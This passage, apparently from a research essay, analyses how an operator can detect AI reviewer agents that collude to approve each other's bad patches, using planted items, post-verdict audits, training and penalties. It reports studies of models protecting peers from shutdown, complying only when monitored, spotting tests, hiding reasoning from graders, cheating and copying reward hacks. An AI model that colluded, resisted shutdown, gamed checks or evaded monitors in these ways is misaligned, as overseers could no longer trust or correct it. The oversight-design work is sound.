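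The closest evidence on ratings comes from the experiments in which models inflated the scores of a peer that faced shutdown. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes a version in which the model also had a tool for shutting the peer down, and instructions to use it if the peer's score was too low. The researchers ran this version under two conditions:

- In the monitored condition, the prompt told the model that the company would review its decisions, and would retrain or replace evaluators that broke company policy.
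- In the unmonitored condition, the prompt told the model that the evaluations ran without company monitoring.

The researchers then checked whether each model inflated scores or avoided the shutdown more often in the unmonitored condition. Some did, and *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes them as pretending to comply only when they expected monitoring.

This is strong evidence that AI raters can behave differently when the prompt tells them their work is monitored, but it doesn't show that they can detect monitoring on their own. The monitored condition also combined two changes, a review of the model's decisions and a threat to retrain or replace it, so either could have produced the compliance.

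Human workers have identified gold questions, and AI raters have changed their ratings when told about monitoring. AI models have also recognised safety tests, but a long artificial scenario with a moral dilemma may be much easier to recognise than one ordinary-looking patch among a hundred. None of these experiments tested whether an AI agent would recognise planted items among its real reviews and favour its allies only on the rest.

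### What recognition costs the operator

Suppose A approves 80% of the bad patches by B and C that it takes for real, and misses 10% of the faults when it judges honestly. If A recognises 90% of the planted patches, it approves this share of the bad ones under an ally's name:

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%

An honest rater would approve 10%. To distinguish the two, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching A, the company needs roughly this many planted patches:

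n = [1.645 × √(h(1 − h)) + 0.84 × √(f(1 − f))]² / (f − h)²

Here h is the honest rater's failure rate and f is A's. With h at 10% and f at 17%, n is about 130. The next table gives n for other recognition rates. The first three values are exact, because the formula underestimates n for small samples.

| Share of planted patches that A recognises | Planted bad patches by allies that A approves | Planted bad patches needed |
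|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 3 |
| 50% | 45% | 11 |
| 75% | 27.5% | 32 |
| 90% | 17% | about 130 |
| 95% | 13.5% | about 500 |
| 99% | 10.7% | about 11,600 |

Moderate recognition does little harm to the test. If A recognised 5% of the planted patches, the rate at which Houston's analysts identified their tests, three planted patches would still be enough. Beyond 90%, the test becomes impractical, because halving the share of patches that A fails to recognise makes it almost four times as long. A has reviewed only 110 real patches, so a test with 130 planted ones would more than double its work.

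The calculation also understates how many patches the company needs, because it assumes the company already knows how often honest raters fail. If the company has to estimate that rate from A's verdicts on strangers' work, it needs about 290 patches under allies' names and another 290 under strangers' names.

An operator who doesn't know the recognition rate may draw the wrong conclusion from a short test. Out of ten planted bad patches by A's allies, A would approve 1.7 on average and an honest rater would approve one, so the company would probably clear A and might trust it more than before.

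Raters who can recognise planted patches are also harder to deter. Suppose one in ten of the bad patches that A sees under C's name is planted, and approving C's bad work earns A a favour worth 3 points. If A can't recognise planted patches, a penalty of more than 30 points for approving one outweighs the favour on average. Now suppose A suspects 90% of the planted patches and 15% of the real ones. Only 1.3% of the patches A doesn't suspect are planted, so the penalty would have to exceed about 230 points. To collude safely, A needs to be confident that a patch is real, so the company can gain something by making real patches look a little more like tests, as well as by making tests look real.

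### Making planted items harder to recognise

The operator should retire a planted patch once any reviewer has seen it, because colluding reviewers share what they learn. New ones made by inserting defects into real patches have a real request and real drafts behind them. Similarly, Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some safety-test scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. This helps, but OpenAI found that a model can recognise a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers, as Infobae reports.

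Planted patches should also match ordinary ones in frequency, timing, authorship and number of faults. This is hard to do while planting enough bad patches under allies' names. If C normally writes ten of the patches A reviews, ten more from C would stand out however well the company disguised each one. The company therefore has to run the test slowly or pool results from several members of a suspected ring.

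Feedback on individual items is harder to withhold, because honest reviewers learn from it. The company could combine planted patches and audited real ones in one quarterly report that tells A how many faults it missed, but not which ones. If A needs an explanation, the company can explain mistakes on both kinds of patch in the same way, so that a message about a missed fault no longer proves that the patch was planted. Penalties should be handled the same way, because if A loses computing budget an hour after approving a planted patch, it can tell that the patch was a test.

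The company can test its planted patches before using them by mixing 50 of them with 50 real ones and asking a program or an AI model with no stake in the result which are planted. Someone guessing would get 59 or more right less than 5% of the time, so a score of 59 or higher suggests that the planted patches share a recognisable feature, which the company should then find and remove.

Missing a planted patch and mistaking a real one for a test are both errors that matter here. A model that labels 45 of the 50 planted patches as tests appears to recognise 90% of them. But if it also labels 40 of the 50 real patches as tests, it is right only 55% of the time overall and can barely tell the two apart.

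A good result is reassuring only if the raters are no more perceptive than the model that took the test and have no more information. The company should therefore use the strongest model it can get, show it everything A would see, including the history of each patch, and repeat the test whenever A's underlying model changes. Asking A directly is less useful, because the question would alert A to the planted patches and a colluding rater has a reason to hide what it notices.

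### Audits chosen after the verdict

A can't recognise which items will be spot-checked if the company chooses them after A has judged them. The system locks each verdict once A submits it, and only afterwards does a program pick some at random for the engineer to check.

The order of the steps matters. If the program makes the draw in the morning and A can read the list, or if A can change a verdict after the engineer opens the file, A can again tell which patches are being checked. A predictable rule for choosing patches causes the same problem. If the engineer always checks the largest ones, A can limit its favours to small ones.

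An AI agent could still suspect that its whole job is a simulation. In a real deployment this does no harm, because an agent that behaves honestly as a result will also do its real work honestly. The suspicion is a more serious problem when a copy of A is tested in a closed environment, where everything except A is artificial. If A may have noticed that the environment is artificial, a clean result is weak evidence.

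Late audits find the ring with much less checking than recognisable planted patches would need. Four of A's 20 reviews of B and C are of bad patches, so auditing 15 of those reviews would find three bad patches on average. A ring member approves at least two of three bad patches from allies 90% of the time, compared with 2.8% for an honest rater. At half an hour per patch, the audits would take the engineer seven and a half hours, while the planted test would need 130 faulty patches.

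An engineer who misjudges one patch in twenty would mistake an average of 0.6 of the 12 good patches for bad ones, so a second engineer should check any patch on which A and the first engineer disagree. This small number of audits is enough only because the company already suspects A, B and C.

### Comparing planted items with audited ones

The two methods reveal more together than separately. If A treats planted patches differently, its results on them will differ from its results on real patches that the engineer audits later. The table below shows the share of bad work that various raters would approve. The last two raters recognise 90% of planted patches and judge them honestly.

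| Rater | Planted, ally's name | Audited, by an ally | Planted, stranger's name | Audited, by a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Honest, but real faults are harder to find | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Colluding, recognises no planted patches | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Colluding, recognises most planted patches | 17% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Careless, recognises most planted patches | 19% | 100% | 19% | 100% |

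The colluder who recognises tests has a gap of 63 points between planted and audited patches by allies, and no gap for strangers. That combination is hard to explain innocently. A gap of equal size for allies and strangers could mean that the rater is careful only on tests, or that the planted faults are too easy. The company can check which is true by giving the audited patches to a few trusted reviewers. If they also miss 30% of the real faults, the rater is probably honest.

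Establishing a gap of 63 points would take about ten bad patches of each kind. A has reviewed only four real bad patches by B and C, so the company would have to pool the three ring members' reviews of each other. Those 60 reviews include about 12 bad patches. The pooled result would apply only to the group.

The audits can expose favouritism on their own, so this comparison is mainly useful for checking whether the planted patches still work. If A, D and E all do much better on the planted patches than on audited patches of similar difficulty, the company should stop relying on the planted ones and replace them.

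peralice found an informal version of such a gap. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of tests designed to tempt models, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. It looked so honest that peralice at first thought the few recorded cases were errors by the graders. But in some of them, Fable had misreported the numbers its own solution used. Fable also cheated on a task from an ordinary benchmark whose flaws nobody had planted. That was only one task, so it is a reason to make the comparison properly and not a measurement of the gap.

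### What training on planted items teaches

An AI developer could go further and train A on planted items, rewarding it for each one it judges correctly. Suppose A approves 80% of planted bad patches by allies before training and 17% afterwards. A may have learned to judge its allies more fairly, in which case its real reviews have improved about as much. Or it may have learned to recognise nine in ten planted patches, and still approve 80% of its allies' real bad work. A earns the same reward either way, so the training doesn't favour honest reviewing.

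Training can strengthen recognition even when nobody intends it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed an older model, o3, through a stage of training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety tests. Over that stage, the share of safety tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned safety testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers use "metagaming" for any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model, outside the story of the task.

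Later safety training barely changed metagaming in one test, where the model faced an impossible coding task and could falsely claim to have finished it. The rate went from 62.1% to 58.3%. In another test, where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Penalising those thoughts directly wouldn't settle the question, because it might only teach the model to hide them.

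A model can also learn behaviour that it shows only when it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere. It refused to help with a terrorist plot until the researchers told it that it would receive a grade and made the grader clearly visible. If good habits can be confined to grading in the same way, A could become scrupulous about anything that looks like a test and keep colluding with B and C otherwise.

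Other results, however, suggest that training on tests can carry over to real work. In earlier experiments described in the same essay, Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then behaved badly on unrelated subjects. In its account of safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI reports that it built tests from incidents in which a model had misbehaved, and that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Such carry-over seems more likely when the tests closely resemble the real work.

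The developer can make honesty easier for A to learn than test-spotting by giving A few clues that a patch is a test. Training on audited real patches would do this best, because the company chooses them after A's verdict, so A gains nothing by trying to spot tests. But few of those patches are bad work by an ally, so the developer would probably need planted patches as well. The developer should also keep some audited patches out of training. If A's favouritism decreases on planted patches but not on these held-out ones, A has learned to recognise tests.

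## What to do when a rater fails a check

Suppose A approves a planted bad patch under C's name. Honest reviewers miss this kind of fault 10% of the time, ring members approve it 80% of the time, and the company believed beforehand that one agent in twenty colludes. After this one failure, the probability that A is colluding is only about 30%. Two failures out of two would raise it to 77%, and three out of three to 96%. Even then, A may just be careless, so the company also needs to check how A rates bad work by strangers.

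A single failure therefore justifies investigation but not punishment. Before choosing a response, the company should confirm the item's true answer, run more checks on A and its allies, and hear A's side.

### From one failed item to the allies

Before A learns about the failed check, the company should lock the record of verdicts and save a copy of A's memory and settings. An engineer who doesn't know A's verdict should then rate the patch again and check whether a reviewer who followed the company's rules could have found the fault.

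If the answer key proves correct, the next checks should cover A's other reviews of B and C, an equal number of A's reviews of strangers, and B's and C's reviews of A. One suspicious case can lead to many others. *Frontiers' Research Integrity team uncovers peer review manipulation network* (2025) describes an investigation that began with a reader's complaint about one article. The academic publisher Frontiers prints its reviewers' names, so the reader could see that one of them seemed to have a conflict of interest. Investigators went through all the authors' earlier submissions, publications and co-authors. They found about 35 people who appeared to be colluding, and Frontiers retracted 122 articles. At least 4,000 articles at seven other publishers also deserved a closer look.

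The agents' messages can help identify allies, but they aren't enough to prove that any agent colluded. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a private channel during group tasks and found that agents often planned to collude but then made ordinary choices. The researchers also looked for collusion without suspicious messages. In 11 of 19 models, pairs with no instruction to collude gained an advantage over the other agents, while an AI judge rated the messages as clearly more collusive in only two. This is weak evidence of hidden collusion, because about half of the models would show some gain by chance.

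While the checks continue, the company can add a reviewer from outside the ring to every patch by B or C that A reviews. This does little harm to A if A is innocent. Journals have a similar interim measure, the "expression of concern". Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, recommends one when doubts about an article are credible but the evidence doesn't yet justify a correction or retraction. The journal may later decide that no change is needed.

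### The appeal

A fair appeal lets the rater see the patch, the supposed fault and the rule allegedly broken. Someone who didn't build the item should decide the case. The rater might show that the answer key is wrong, or that nobody could have followed the rule.

An AI rater can produce a plausible excuse, and some models have already invented technical grounds for helping a peer. The company should therefore give more weight to what A wrote at the time of the review than to its later explanations. The company can also have fresh runs of the saved copy of A review the same patch ten times under C's name and ten times under H's. If the copy finds the fault nine times for H and once for C, an innocent oversight is hard to believe. A result that shows no favoritism toward C is less conclusive, because the copy may suspect a test.

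Appeals need a deadline. Under COPE's guidelines, a journal shouldn't delay a retraction because the authors are slow or uncooperative. Some raters won't contest the finding. After ICML punished reviewers for using language models, Agarwal and colleagues thanked those who had written in to admit the violation and accept responsibility.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The company needs to be more certain of collusion when a mistake would do more harm. If a response would do harm h to an honest rater and bring benefit b against a colluder, it is worthwhile on average when the probability of collusion exceeds h / (h + b). For adding an extra reviewer, h might be a quarter of b, so the threshold is 20% and one failed check justifies it. If removing an honest rater does nine times as much harm as removing a colluder does good, the threshold is 90%. COPE's *Addressing concerns about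 systematic manipulation of the publication process* also grades its recommended actions by whether confidence in the evidence is low, medium or high.

| Response | Evidence needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Discount A's past approvals of allies | Confirmed failures on allies' work | The company overlooks an ally |
| Lower A's weight in future | Enough checks to estimate A's error rate for allies and strangers | B and C keep their full weight |
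| Fine A | Breach of a published rule that A could have followed | The favour is worth more than the fine |
| Retrain A | A repeatable fault, and access to the model's weights | A learns to recognise the training items |
| Reset A's memory | A copy without the memory judges fairly | The same incentive brings the habit back |
| Remove A | Repeated failures on new items, upheld on appeal | The replacement learns the habit from B and C |

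The company can discount A's verdicts on allies more heavily than those on strangers, which may still be sound. Suppose A approves all of its ally C's good patches and 80% of the bad ones. If 80% of C's patches are good, A's approval raises the probability that a particular one is good only to 83%, so it provides almost no information. Approval from an honest reviewer who is right 90% of the time would raise it to 97%.

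*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists penalties an operator can use before considering a permanent ban: cutting off an agent's private messages or shared memory, restricting it to low-value work, or suspending it for a fixed period. A developer can evade these penalties by changing the agent slightly, renaming it and bringing it back with a clean record, so the operator should record which model, memory and instructions each agent uses.

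### What stopped collusion that had already formed

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono tested several of these responses on pairs of agents that had already begun to accept each other's work without the complete log their rule required. For each of three models, 15 pairs played with rewards until both agents had done this in two episodes. Cahyono saved each pair's history then and resumed all 45 under different conditions. Including side experiments, there were 1,325 runs.

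The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log:

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Fine with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
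| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| One agent replaced, reward off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward on | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward on | 12% | 79% | 16% |

The fine took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted work without the log. A correct acceptance earned 10 points, so accepting good work without the log now earned nothing, the same as rejecting it, and rejecting earned more only when the work was faulty. If partners were right 87% of the time, rejecting would earn an average of 2.6 points more per verdict. The fine was therefore large enough in theory to favor rejecting, but the agents had only four episodes in which to notice this.

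Without an explanation, the fine had no clear effect on any model. The audit message told the agent that the log had never arrived and that accepting without it broke the rule. The message reduced mutual acceptance in all 15 GPT-6-Luna histories, but in only six of DeepSeek's and three of Gemini's. The change in Gemini could be due to chance.

Cahyono replaced one agent in each colluding pair by wiping its memory and leaving its partner's intact. With the reward off, the newcomer never accepted work without the log, so mutual acceptance stopped, but the old colluder still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts on GPT-6-Luna, 99% on DeepSeek and 56% on Gemini. With the reward on, the newcomer learned to accept unverified work too. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs on GPT-6-Luna, all 15 on DeepSeek and 13 of 15 on Gemini, and in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer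 was a different model.

Deleting both past messages and private reflections ended mutual acceptance when the reward was off, but with the reward on, DeepSeek pairs soon returned to it. Deleting only one of the two was unreliable even with the reward off. Deleting only the messages ended mutual acceptance on GPT-6-Luna and cut it to 45% on Gemini, but left it at 100% on DeepSeek. Deleting only the reflections left it at 66% or more on all three models.

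If the company replaced A but kept B, C and the bonus for approvals, the replacement could pick up the same habits. Resetting all three would help at first but wouldn't solve the problem permanently.

### Repairing the rule before punishing the breach

The most reliable response was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the saved pairs that messages could now carry complete logs and planted faults in one agent's work for three episodes. The former colluders accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases on GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 on DeepSeek and 2 of 45 on Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none of the faulty work.

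In a side experiment with ten GPT-6-Luna histories, a new rule required only that partners send the last line of their test output, which fits in a short message. Partners sent it in 55 of 60 cases, and the former colluders rejected the other five.

Before the company fines A for approving patches without reading the test logs, it should check that A can open them. If the review tool cuts the logs short, the fine punishes A for the company's mistake, and any replacement will face the same problem. If agents keep breaking the rule after the repair, another option is retraining, which nearly eliminated the habit in one model in *PROVE*.

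Removing the message limit also made the colluders look innocent, because agents that had routinely accepted unverified work then passed a planted-fault test almost perfectly. If the company tests A with a complete log and plenty of time, A may reject the planted patch and then go back to approving real ones based on a summary. The test should therefore include the same shortened logs, deadlines, rewards and memory that A has in its real work.

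These results come from one game, mostly with code-checking tasks. Cahyono used only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily. The task matters too. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead, mutual acceptance occurred in only one of 20 episodes after the fine with an audit message. We also can't tell from these experiments how a ring that judges strangers fairly would respond.

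### A ladder of penalties that worked

Fines did much better in a simulated market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two AI firms decide each round how much of two products to make. Without rules, the firms often divided the market so that each dominated one product. A program monitored their output and responded to signs of collusion with a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Each firm saw its current status and how to recover. Two rounds of improved behaviour earned a credit that could reduce a fine.

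Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without rules, 44.4% with only a written ban and 5.6% with the penalties. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough.

Unlike the agents in the verification game, these firms could obey the rule and still make a profit. They also had more time to react and faced fines that grew. The experiment tested all the parts together, so it can't show which mattered most. The program also looked for some of the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those patterns. A company that copies the ladder should judge its success by late audits that play no part in setting the penalties.

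### Re-rating the work the ring approved

Each of the twelve agents has written about 37 patches, so A, B and C have written about 110 between them. About 54 of those had an ally among their three reviewers. An engineer could re-rate all 54 in 27 hours, at half an hour each. If a patch needs two approvals, the most urgent are the six or so that had two allies as reviewers, because those two could approve a bad patch without the third reviewer. If A also marks down patches from agents outside the group, the engineer should re-rate a sample of A's rejections.

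As in the audits, the engineer shouldn't see the authors' names or the old verdicts. If a patch turns out to be good, the company can keep it, even if A never read it. Journals often retract corruptly reviewed papers in bulk. Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* reports that a wider investigation at one Elsevier journal led to 120 retractions. Bulk retractions can affect authors who knew nothing about the fraud, so COPE now recommends offering them a new review before the retraction notice appears. Similarly, C should lose any computing budget earned from a bad patch, but shouldn't be fined unless there is evidence that C took part.

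Other agents may already have learned from the ring's bad patches. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade cheating to pass it. When the team's record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 96% of agents cheated too. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut this only to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

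Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases. Still, the company should remove bad patches from the files that agents read, rather than just label them as withdrawn, and keep copies in a private archive for appeals.

Agents that have seen a bad example may need attention too. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, so passing on short notes may be safer than passing on the full history.

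### What to tell the raters

The company should announce in advance its audit rate, the rules its checks enforce, and what happens after a failure. COPE's *Practical guidance* likewise calls for journal policies that specify what actions will follow. An announcement deters some misconduct and makes a later penalty fairer. However, telling raters which item they failed makes that item unusable for future checks and shows them what other tests may look like.

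Giving no reason also has a drawback, since the unexplained fine had less effect than the one with an audit message. That message stated the broken rule without revealing a secret test, because every acceptance without a log broke the rule. The company could likewise tell A that it approved several patches without opening the test logs, without saying which ones.

Other raters need a warning that doesn't show them how the ring worked. In Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate do it. When an honest agent sent a message naming the faulty test and the rule, the number fell to 12, and a second message reduced it to two. Warnings were much less effective once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated after receiving one.

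The company could also promise leniency to the first member who reports a ring. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests giving later reports smaller benefits, so each member worries another will confess first. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes that agents pay a deposit when they join and lose it if their collusion is verified. Forfeited deposits then fund rewards for agents that report misconduct. Rewards also tempt agents to invent accusations, so the company should pay them only after re-rating confirms the report.

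### When the accused rater is honest

If the nine agents outside the ring each review one planted bad patch and miss such faults 10% of the time, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them fails. A company that fined reviewers after a single failure would regularly fine honest ones.

Unfair failures can also affect other agents' behaviour. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing that six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, although they had seen no cheating. None cheated when the record was empty. A note admitting that the test was faulty reduced copying of an accepted cheat from 86% to 44% on GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% on GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95% to 81% on GPT-5.6 Luna.

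Honest reviewers may also become too strict. If D sees E lose budget for approving a colleague's faulty patch, D can protect itself by rejecting anything doubtful from the agents it works with most. D would then reject some good patches, and the company might mistake the stricter reviews for better ones. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* warns that harsh penalties can discourage useful cooperation. The company can watch for this by planting good patches and checking whether reviewers reject more of them after each round of penalties.

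When an appeal succeeds, the company should restore the rater's budget and weight, delete the failure from its record, and tell everyone who heard the accusation. If the item itself was wrong, the company should make the same corrections for every other rater who failed it. It should not make public statements until the facts are settled. ICML's organisers first announced that the rejected papers belonged to all 506 reviewers they had flagged, and later had to correct the number to 398.
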